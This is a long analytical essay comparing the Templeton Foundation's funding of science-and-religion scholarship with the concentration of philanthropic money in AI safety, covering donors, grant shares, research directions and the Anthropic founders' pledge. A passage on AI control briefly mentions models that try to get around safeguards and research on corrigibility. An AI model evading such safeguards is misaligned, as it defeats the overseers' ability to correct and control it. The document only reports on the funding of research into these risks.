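The stronger defence is that dialogue with religious people helps science. Rees, who is not a believer, has argued that scientists who seem hostile to all religion make it harder to oppose movements that really are against science. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has acted on a similar view since the 1990s through its programme Dialogue on Science, Ethics, and Religion. By 2011 the foundation had given that programme about $5.4 million. It also gave $3.75 million for the AAAS seminary project and then $6.2 million for a second phase, the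 largest grant on its 2018 list. These grants total about $15.3 million.

In the seminaries, the AAAS's reputation mainly benefits science, because the clergy are learning from scientists. A critic can reply that the foundation still gains a distinguished partner. The AAAS could have looked for a donor with no interest in religion, but such a donor would have had little reason to pay for science lessons in seminaries.

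### The Royal Society's refusal

The foundation paid for a lecture series at the Royal Society in 2004. The Observer's *Creationism call divides Royal Society* (2008) reports that fellows including Paul Nurse, a Nobel Prize-winning cancer researcher, complained about the financial link. In 2007 the society considered accepting Templeton money for one of its programmes, but eleven fellows, including Kroto, lobbied against the plan and stopped it. Five of the eleven were Nobel laureates. As of 2010 the society had not worked with the foundation again, although Rees, then its president, and some other fellows had done so individually.

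The eleven people made up less than 1% of the society's fellows. Their success showed that a small, distinguished group could block the money, but it is weak evidence of what the other fellows thought. Rees and the others could still take part in Templeton projects, so by refusing, the society kept its name away from the foundation without condemning the work the foundation funded.

The objections were about more than money. In 2008 Kroto and another laureate, Richard Roberts, demanded that the society dismiss its director of education, Michael Reiss, an ordained Anglican. Reiss had reportedly called for schools to teach creationism in science classes, though he said he had been misquoted. A spokesman defended him, but he soon had to resign. *Faith and science were once friendlier bedfellows* (Reisz, 2010) quotes Kroto as saying that all religious people fail "the main requirement for honest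 scientific discussion".

Anyone with that opinion would have opposed a foundation like Templeton's no matter how it spent its money. The 2007 refusal is therefore only weak evidence that the foundation's conduct had damaged the field's standing.

### An essay in France and a conference in California

The website of the CNRS, France's national research agency, carries an essay by Guillaume Lecointre, a biologist and professor at the natural history museum in Paris. The essay's title links the foundation to "presentable forms" of philosophical creationism. Accounts of the foundation sometimes list the CNRS among its institutional critics because of this essay, but it does not seem to reflect a formal decision by the agency.

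In *Le créationnisme et le contour des sciences*, Lecointre distinguishes philosophical creationism, the view that something outside matter and mind created them, from scientific creationism, which tries to prove the creation by scientific means. He says that science cannot test the philosophical view. He puts the Templeton Foundation only in the philosophical category, with the description "when theology finances science", and acknowledges that organisations of this type accept evolution.

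Lecointre objects to them because they recruit scientists to answer theological questions and, he says, undermine the rule that scientists look only for material causes. He explains in *La théorie de l'évolution est-elle compatible avec les croyances religieuses ?* that science became more powerful by limiting its methods in this way. His objection applies to Margaret Poloma's wish to treat God as an actor, but it applies poorly to Tegmark's physics and most research on forgiveness, which look for ordinary causes.

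The foundation was meanwhile paying to promote the debate in France. A grant description on the John Templeton Foundation website cites "exceptional results" in the French press in 2010, including cover stories in Le Point and Le Figaro Magazine, and proposes a website for scholars, journalists and others. The applicants evidently expected cover stories to impress the foundation, which modestly supports the critics' suspicion that it cared about public prestige as well as research.

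In November 2006, critics of the foundation gathered at the Salk Institute in California for a conference called Beyond Belief. Robert Zeps, who helped pay for it, wanted to challenge the foundation's efforts to reconcile science with religion. He said he did not want to fund scientists "to say mean things about religion", and he hoped that people who had made fortunes in technology would speak up for science. Several speakers still disparaged religion. Dawkins called it "brainwashing", and the anthropologist Melvin Konner complained that the meeting had come to resemble a "den of vipers".

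The participants were more varied than this suggests. They included Charles Harper, from the foundation, and Paul Davies and Jonathan Haidt, who had both accepted its money. Still, the conference was a very small counterweight to the foundation. Beyond Belief became a series of meetings, but none of its backers spent nearly as much as the foundation did.

### The mood among researchers

When Templeton died in July 2008, a *Nature* editorial called his case "an unusual, and notable, exception" to the welcome researchers usually give rich donors. The biologists Cobb and Coyne (2008) wrote a letter in reply. In *Faith in science*, published in the same journal, Waldrop (2011) asked why a foundation that claimed to be a friend of science made so many researchers uneasy. Jerry Coyne, interviewed for the article, called the foundation "sneakier than the creationists". *Nature on Templeton* (Coyne,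 2011) reproduces long extracts from the article.

The most informative of the other interviews was with John Cacioppo, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. Shortly before he started a Templeton project in 2007, he published survey data linking religious affiliation to worse health among African Americans. He assumed that the foundation wanted the opposite result and expected a protest, but when someone told him to look at its website, he found his result on the front page.

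Cacioppo's story is good evidence that the foundation didn't punish unwelcome results. It also shows that an established scientist expected a protest before anyone had complained. A junior researcher with the same expectation might have left the analysis out without the foundation ever knowing.

Michael Shermer, the editor of Skeptic magazine, edited a series of essays for the foundation on whether science makes belief in God obsolete. He told Waldrop that the foundation had never hinted at "any kind of ideological slant". A reader of Coyne's blog replied that Shermer had missed the point, because his participation gave the foundation credibility whether or not anyone pressured him. This is also Dennett's argument, and Shermer's account doesn't rebut it.

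Another reader went further and argued that the foundation welcomed negative results because publishing them made it look like an ordinary scientific funder. But if hiding results and publishing them both count against the foundation, nothing it did with a result could count in its favour.

Scott Atran, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, blamed the political climate for much of the unease. He thought the rise of the Christian right, radical Islam and religiously motivated terrorism had made many scientists see all religion as fundamentalism opposed to reason. Coyne replied that most scientists' reactions were "not reflexive, but thoughtful". If Atran was right, hostility to the foundation should have eased as those conflicts faded from the news, even without changes to its programmes. Dennett's view of the foundation had softened by 2023, but he credited changes in its policies.

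It is hard to tell from these disputes how many scientists agreed with the critics, because the same few people keep appearing. Kroto took part in Beyond Belief in 2006, lobbied the Royal Society in 2007, attacked the Oxford grant and Reiss in 2008, and appeared in Nature and The Independent in 2011. He told Waldrop there was "a distinct feeling in the research community" that the Templeton Prize went to senior scientists willing to say something nice about religion. He may have been right, but nobody seems to have polled researchers about it.

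### What taking the money costs

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of science at Florida State University, had taken Templeton money and saw nothing dishonourable in it. But he told Type Investigations he was relieved that no Templeton grant had paid for his latest book, because otherwise the New Atheists "would claim that I am just a paid spokesman".

A grant can make a scholar's honest opinion less persuasive to a suspicious reader. This matters more when one donor pays for much of a field, because such a reader can dismiss a large part of it. The foundation could therefore lower the field's credibility even if every grantee wrote what they would have written without the money.

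Grayling called the choice facing scholars "a serious ethical dilemma", and Carroll compromised. He would take part in scientific projects that the foundation funded, such as Tegmark's institute, as long as they weren't presented solely under its name. This rule makes sense if the main harm comes from lending the foundation one's name. It does less to limit the foundation's power to choose topics, because Templeton money still determines which physics the institute can afford.

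Coyne wanted scientists to refuse Templeton money altogether. When the foundation funded tests of the extended evolutionary synthesis, he told the journal Science that his colleagues shouldn't accept the grant, because linking science and religion "slants the way science is done" (WORLD, *Templeton Foundation funds search for 'evolutionary rethink'*). Researchers in Britain, Sweden and the United States accepted it anyway. Coyne also rejects the theory they wanted to test, so he would have lost nothing by refusing the grant himself. Even Dawkins once accepted Templeton money to appear at an event, according to Philadelphia Magazine.

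### Political money

Some of the suspicion was about politics. In 2008 Jack Templeton and his wife gave more than $1 million to support Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California. He also gave money to Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which had campaigned against the Democratic presidential candidate John Kerry in 2004, and $100,000 to American Crossroads, a Republican campaign group.

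All of this money was Jack's own. A lifelong friend told Type Investigations that he was "exceedingly scrupulous" about keeping his private life separate from the foundation, and most people who knew its work agreed. David Myers, the trustee who had predicted the result of the prayer trial, published a Christian case for gay marriage while Jack was president.

Criticism of the foundation's own grants is fairer. Besides the $1 million for the Heritage Foundation, it gave the libertarian Cato Institute more than $200,000 between 2005 and 2008. Together these grants came to about $300,000 a year, less than 0.5 per cent of what the foundation gave away annually by 2010. Mauro De Lorenzo, who ran its free-enterprise programme, said he would be delighted to fund left-of-centre think tanks that met the donor's intent, and attributed their absence to "not knowing each other". He still held a post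 at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank the foundation had also funded.

Such grants continued after Jack's death in 2015, so he cannot have been the only reason for them. The foundation's third-largest grant in 2018 was $3.1 million for the Atlas Economic Research Foundation. The grant probably reflects the founder's own interest in free enterprise.

For scientists, the foundation's most damaging link was to climate change denial. The sociologist Robert Brulle listed it among the largest donors between 2003 and 2010 to the movement that denies climate change. He counted all gifts to the organisations involved, including money for unrelated work, so the ranking doesn't show that the foundation meant to fund climate denial. But the political grants affected how outsiders saw the foundation. The Observer's article about the Royal Society called the foundation "a conservative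 US organisation". A historian with a Templeton grant could therefore face questions about politics as well as religion.

### Measuring the field's standing

The field probably gained more standing than it lost. Oxford and the AAAS put their names to Templeton-funded work, and the Royal Society is the only major scientific institution clearly known to have refused the money. Grantees lost credibility mainly with critics, many of whom objected to mixing science and religion anyway. But universities sometimes take money for subjects they don't much respect, so the gain in visibility is more certain than the gain in esteem.

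Posts in secular universities are the easiest sign of acceptance to count. The historian John Hedley Brooke was Oxford's first professor of science and religion from 1999 to 2006, in a chair named after Andreas Idreos rather than Templeton. According to Gresham College (2010), he also gave the History of Science Society's Distinguished Lecture in 2001 and directed a European Science Foundation network on science and human values. These honours came from outside the field, but they are better evidence of respect for Brooke than for his subject, because he was already a leading historian of science and had edited one of that discipline's main journals.

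A fuller count would record who first paid for each post and whether the university funded it itself after the grant ended. Continued funding would show that the university valued the subject.

Money from other funders is another sign of acceptance. *Yet more science-n-religion*, a post on the blog Butterflies and Wheels, challenged readers to name any work on science and religion that had nothing to do with Templeton. The European Commission's grant to the Oxford anthropologists partly meets the challenge, although the anthropologists shared staff and offices with a Templeton project. A better test would be to record the funders acknowledged in *Zygon* and *Theology and Science* papers each year. If the share of papers with other backers rose, the field would be winning support from people with no attachment to Templeton's aims.

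Researchers could also count how often biologists, physicists and historians cite those journals. They would need to exclude citations by authors with Templeton grants, because the foundation pays scientists to write about the subject. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

The sociologist Elaine Ecklund, at Rice University, has surveyed scientists about religion. In *Russell Blackford reviews Elaine Ecklund’s latest religion-osculating book* (2020), a post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne complains that Templeton grants have supported her almost continuously, and accuses her of sometimes presenting the data disingenuously. He is a committed opponent, and the funding doesn't make her numbers wrong. But her surveys would be more convincing as a measure of the field's standing if the field's main funder hadn't paid for them.

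An experiment could measure how much a Templeton Foundation grant damages a grantee's reputation. Researchers could send scientists the same summary of a study, naming the Templeton Foundation as the funder in half the copies and the National Science Foundation in the rest. If scientists rated the Templeton copies lower for quality, the difference would be the size of the damage. Repeating the experiment with historians and philosophers would show whether natural scientists penalize Templeton funding more than they do.

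### How the field sees its dependence

Scholars in the field have recently begun to discuss their dependence on philanthropic funding in public. In 2023, the American Academy of Religion's unit on science, technology and religion hosted a roundtable on how philanthropies shape the areas they support and what constraints they impose on scholars. These questions were therefore coming from within the field as well as from its opponents. When the foundation closed its philosophy department that year, philosophers raised similar worries about relying on what Daily Nous called the largest single funder of philosophical projects in the United States.

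Some grantees think the answer to concerns about Templeton's influence is more donors. Anjan Chatterjee, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had $240,000 from Templeton Religion Trust to study how art enhances understanding, told Philadelphia Magazine that if Templeton was skewing research, the solution was "to find more funding sources for the work" rather than for Templeton to fund less. Heather Templeton Dill, then the foundation's president, also wished the fields it supported had more funding.

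But the foundation's wealth may discourage other funders. A public agency choosing between two neglected subjects has less reason to fund the one that already has a rich patron, especially if some of its reviewers distrust that patron. Interviews with agency officials could show whether they turn down proposals on science and religion because they expect Templeton to pay, or whether they receive few such proposals because scholars apply to Templeton first.

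## AI safety's funders: sums, concentration and research directions

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals that differ from what people intended. Some of it is technical, such as finding out how a model reaches its answers, and some concerns the laws and institutions that should govern AI.

Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the field started with modest gifts from a few private donors. In 2026 its donors expected to give more than $1.8 billion. That is nearly three quarters of what the John Templeton Foundation gave to all its causes between 1987 and 2025.

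### What the donors give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the most detailed public list of these donors. Manifund runs a website where people post funding proposals, and is itself one of the smaller funders on the list. The figures below are in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
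| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Longview mainly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving.

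Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 per cent for 2025 to 54 per cent for 2026. Its giving more than doubles, but other funders' giving rises more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

Economists sometimes express concentration as the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. They square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The result for AI safety is about 1.8 funders for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, so funding is becoming less concentrated but still depends on very few sources.

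A funder's share mattered as much as the strength of its preference in the worked example of selective funding, so these percentages need to be reliable. The 2025 percentage is fairly firm. Manifund counted $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85 million from Coefficient's fund for global catastrophic risks in general. If only the AI fund is counted, the share is 67 per cent. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building that year, which would make the share 69 per cent.

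Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is much less certain, and the evidence supports only a rough estimate of about half. Its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks of all kinds, and if $700 million of that went to AI, its share would be 45 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. If it gave only $130 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 58 per cent. Longview's figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

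Coefficient Giving's public database also omits some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, which is more than the bulletin's total for all the other funders in 2025. Some money appears in the table twice because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this double counting makes little difference to the overall picture.

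### Where applicants can turn

There are fewer independent sources of money than funders. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he also backs Lightcone Commons. Adding these gifts to Coefficient Giving's total raises the share only from 54 to about 56 per cent. But until 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was an alternative whose rounds included none of his money.

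Different people choose the grants, though. Part-time recommenders advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a separate panel of evaluators advises Lightcone Commons. Templeton also let others choose who received its course awards.

Most of the money is hard to apply for. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had no open application process for AI safety proposals in November. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, though it invites proposals on some subjects and one of its teams takes general applications. The six other funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. Moskovitz supports the two largest of the six.

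The organisations that make small grants to newcomers have changed. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024, mostly in modest sums to individuals and new projects. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient Giving therefore still funds some of the people entering the field, even where BlueDot chooses them.

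### Governments and companies

Manifund's totals leave out government spending and nearly all company spending. A separate public dataset that includes governments lists 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Of these, 79 are grants and programme budgets, worth $764 million in total. The dataset's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a single philanthropy supplying half of a $1.85 billion total three years later.

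The claim could be right for 2023 itself. The British government set aside £100 million (about $125 million at the compiler's exchange rate) for its AI taskforce. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about $46 million to AI safety that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million.

But many of the government entries in this comparison are announced budgets, while most of the philanthropic entries are grants already made. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years and Australia's $20 million covers four. Even so, the itemised philanthropic grants in the dataset total $415 million for the whole period, against $339 million from governments, so governments can only have been ahead in recent years.

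The dataset is least complete for those years because it lacks Open Philanthropy's total for 2025. Manifund's figure for that year, $409 million, is larger than all the government money in the dataset. With that sum included, philanthropy was almost certainly ahead again by 2025, if it had ever fallen behind.

The total for Open Philanthropy also depends on whether one counts its itemised grants, which come to $177 million, or its annual totals, which come to about $305 million up to 2024. The compiler keeps the two series separate to avoid double counting. Neither series can be directly extended with Manifund's figures. Open Philanthropy gave between $28 million and $50 million to technical safety in 2024, depending on the method, whereas the $409 million for 2025 also covers governance and other catastrophic risks. The enormous increase between those figures is therefore partly due to a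 change of definition.

Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total falls only from 54 to 51 per cent when a year of support from two other sources is added. The British government's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £50 million a year, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years.

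Counting company research could lower Coefficient Giving's share much more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers but don't publish comparable budgets for their work. If AI companies spent as much on safety as all the listed philanthropies together, Coefficient Giving's share would be 27 per cent. Some company support was never given a monetary value. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

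University salaries made Templeton's share of philosophy hard to measure in the same way. The philanthropic share describes the position of an independent research group fairly well, but that of a safety researcher at Anthropic very poorly.

### Whether research follows the money

The dataset's compiler also counted preprints, papers posted online before formal publication, in 23 research directions and compared the counts with grants. The most striking result was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, where preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 with only about $1 million in recorded grants.

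To compare research directions, the compiler estimated how many papers each should have produced by multiplying its grants by the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected, which suggests that researchers took it up long before donors did.

That result would reverse if the comparison included Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that raised $50 million from investors. The compiler left this money out because investors expect a return. Including it would raise interpretability's funding about 49-fold, and the direction would then have slightly fewer papers than expected. The comparison also omits Anthropic's interpretability team, which has published some of the best-known work on the subject, and any interpretability projects that donors funded through general grants.

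Interpretability also grew no faster than AI safety as a whole, so its growth may need no special explanation. The compiler's separate count of all AI safety preprints, which includes each paper only once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. This was an almost elevenfold increase, compared with nine and a half times for interpretability.

AI governance shows the opposite pattern in the dataset, with funding appearing to have grown ahead of research papers. Recorded grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. More than half of that rise had come by 2022, when the total was $10.3 million, so donors had begun giving more before ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. But the series omits 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. That grant alone was three times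 the 2023 figure, so the rise looks steady partly because of which years the compiler chose. Governance scholars also publish many policy reports and law articles, which a count of preprints misses.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal rational agent would behave, is the clearest example of a research direction that faded. It was one of the field's original subjects, but the main organization working on it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The compiler thinks donors stopped finding abstract theory convincing once large language models made experiments possible.

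The dataset can't establish that funders caused the decline in theoretical work, because researchers may have lost confidence in the theory at the same time and for the same reason as funders did. Grants to agent foundations were high for the number of preprints it produced. Foundations and strategy together fell from 67 per cent of events before 2014 to 6 per cent from 2024, but the number of these events hardly changed, because the total rose from nine in the first period to more than eighty in the last. Some money is still available for research on corrigibility, meaning AI systems that let people correct them. A small fund for this work gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

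AI control offers better evidence that funding came before the research. Researchers in this area design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Redwood Research, which developed much of the approach, began in 2021 and received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over three years. It had no formal programme of control research until 2023. Open Philanthropy funded the group before that programme existed, so it seems to have been backing the researchers more than commissioning work on a topic.

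Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, developed in the opposite order. Specialist groups were already at work in 2022 and 2023, but almost all of the $97 million recorded for evaluations, most of it from governments, arrived in 2024 and 2025. Here too the compiler counted the whole budgets of some national institutes as funding for evaluations, although the institutes also do other work.

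A research direction can also grow because companies need it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and became a standard way to build commercial chatbots. The dataset has no itemised grants for it, yet preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Research on divine action has no commercial buyers, so it could not grow this way. Donors therefore probably have less control over the most useful parts of AI safety than Templeton had over much of science and religion.

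All these comparisons are weaker because they rely on keyword counts. The compiler's first search for "interpretability" returned a lot of ordinary machine learning, and dropping the bare word from the search cut the count severalfold. Counts can also miss research that predates its name. "Agent foundations" hardly appears in preprints before 2024, although people had been doing that research for at least a decade.

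### Two physicists in both histories

The Templeton philanthropies and AI safety have a small historical connection. In 2005 the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the Foundational Questions Institute with $6.2 million in seed money from the John Templeton Foundation. This is presumably part of the foundation's $8.8 million for 2006 to 2009. Tegmark said the Templeton money came with "no strings attached". The institute has since made 234 grants worth $27 million.

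In 2014 the two men helped found the Future of Life Institute. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which led to an open letter. Later that year it made some of the first grants for AI safety research, for which Elon Musk had given $10 million. The dataset records a total of $39 million in grants from the institute. It is now a minor funder, with eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025.

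The two institutes did similar jobs. Tegmark told Type Investigations that the physics conferences were "a coming-out-of-the-closet experience", because scientists could return to the questions that first drew them to science. The Puerto Rico meeting gave AI researchers a respectable place to discuss dangers that many of their colleagues thought far-fetched. Running the first institute probably taught Tegmark and Aguirre something about making an unfashionable subject acceptable. The institutes shared people and perhaps methods, but there is no sign that Templeton money paid for the Future of Life Institute's early AI grants or that the foundation's religious interests influenced them.

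### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 AI safety seemed to have gained a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By August it had given $18.7 million to named AI safety projects, or about $32 million by a broader estimate. Redwood received $6.6 million of that.

FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to give money back. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The fund had pledged about $160 million, but some of that was for pandemics and other causes, so AI safety lost less than the total the fund left unpaid.

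FTX's collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Redwood, for example, still had a $5.3 million grant from it in 2023. Groups that had relied on FTX alone were worse off. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Effective altruism, a movement influential among AI safety donors, tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

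### Fortunes from AI companies

The next large donors are likely to come from AI companies. AI safety and AI development have shared some funders from early on. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his institute's main donor. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor.

The sums are now vastly larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the charitable money could come through three channels:

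- The company has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company would add about $53 billion in matching gifts. Both estimates assume a price of about $95.
- The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their personal stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is 28 times the John Templeton Foundation's endowment.

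The founders' pledge isn't legally binding. In its filing, the company calls it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when. Its value also changes quickly. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. The public offering added more than $30 billion to that estimate within a month.

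The shares then fell from $97.17 at the close of their first day, 19 November, to $87.64 two trading days later. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes a wider sell-off in technology and chip stocks, as investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off soon enough. By 25 November the shares were below the $83 offer price (Sunil, *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, 2026). They rose 11 per cent two days later (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

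Each $1 fall in the share price cuts the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving expects to give for catastrophic risks in all of 2026. The fall between the first close and 23 November cut the pledge's value by about $13 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

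Hardly any of this money can have reached AI safety yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out the money.

It is also unclear how much money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's early commitments include $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $150 million to place young workers at nonprofits and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending, not research funding.

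Even a small fraction of the founders' pledge would change the field. If they kept the pledge at its $83 value, spent it evenly over ten years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $1.12 billion a year from them. Added to the funders' 2026 totals, that would make up 38 per cent of the money and reduce Coefficient Giving's share to 34 per cent. If they gave a hundredth, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 51 per cent.

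Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes are AI resilience, life sciences and support for civil society. The resilience programme includes work on the safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people, and protection against biological and cyber attacks, so its grants will only partly fund AI safety research in the usual sense.

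More donors of this kind would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna but increase its dependence on AI stocks. The OpenAI Foundation, the Public Benefit Fund, and Anthropic's founders and employees would all lose wealth in the same crash. A long fall in AI shares could therefore shrink several budgets at once, whereas FTX's failure removed one donor.

Expectations of this wealth already affect spending. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected much more money to go to such work in future. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization might grow a lot, partly to "spend faster in response to these trends". Donors who spend more now because they expect others to take over later will have less left if AI shares collapse.

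Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in those companies.

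## Which of the effects recur in AI safety

Five effects of Templeton's money could recur in AI safety: applicants anticipating what the funder wants, neglected subjects, insiders with overlapping roles, borrowed or damaged credibility, and sudden exits by funders. Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding enough to make all five plausible. But the evidence is thinner than for Templeton, and much of it comes from Coefficient Giving's own staff and donors, or from people who want more money to go elsewhere.

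### Anticipating the funder

The Belfast researchers assured the Templeton Foundation that their project fitted its donor's mandate. In AI safety, the pressure to suit a funder may begin earlier, when an organisation chooses its strategy. An adviser to large donors wrote in July 2026 that he had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He runs a small global health fund and admits that he would gain if donors spread their money more widely. The organisations he described may not have worked on AI.

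His account is believable because some groups depend so heavily on one donor that their managers would be careless not to ask what the donor thinks. Benjamin Todd wrote in December 2024, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, that organisations often got 80 per cent of their funding from Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs.

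Funders sometimes tell grantees what they want. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking is proud of having encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans, with more computing power and higher salaries. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Both may well use the money better than anyone else could. But when a funder asks for bigger plans and then pays for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether the ambition came from the grantee or the funder.

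Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns of this danger in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He describes the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. To avoid it, he prefers to fund any proposal that looks cost-effective enough, whatever strategy it follows. This helps only if the staff can recognise a good proposal based on a strategy they don't share.

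Some evidence suggests that grantees think independently of their funders. Coefficient Giving's staff say that its grantees often disagree with one another and with the funder, and that some don't believe AI could cause a global catastrophe. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes grantees in that movement as "unusually frank with grantmakers". But grantees risk less by disagreeing about a subject the funder already supports than by proposing one it might reject.

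Applicants very likely anticipate Coefficient Giving's wishes. It is unknown how often this changes their research rather than their proposals, and the same uncertainty made the Belfast case hard to judge.

### Blind spots and excluded subjects

By 2024, better AI models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, but Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to spend more on them. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it describes itself as "now playing catch-up" and says it is relieved that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of this work. Its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

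Todd put part of the shortfall down to trouble with hiring. If he is right, independent research groups across the field had less money partly because one organisation couldn't fill a few jobs. A funder with a twentieth of the money could have had the same trouble with little effect on the field. The delay mainly affected the independent groups. Other technical research continued because AI companies have their own safety teams, and the number of papers kept rising.

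Other gaps were deliberate. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects without naming them in its announcement. Todd's list of what it had stopped funding includes:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on whether AI systems could be sentient
- organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
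- programmes for high-school students.

Todd guessed that organisations in the categories Good Ventures avoided, or only partly funded, had access to about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he estimated that these organisations faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round and gave over $19 million, but he still saw funding gaps.

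An estimate from Coefficient Giving supports his view. In 2025 it said that it could typically recommend grants to other donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, meaning the least promising grants that Good Ventures makes. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But such grants would have been rare if other funders had already been filling the gaps.

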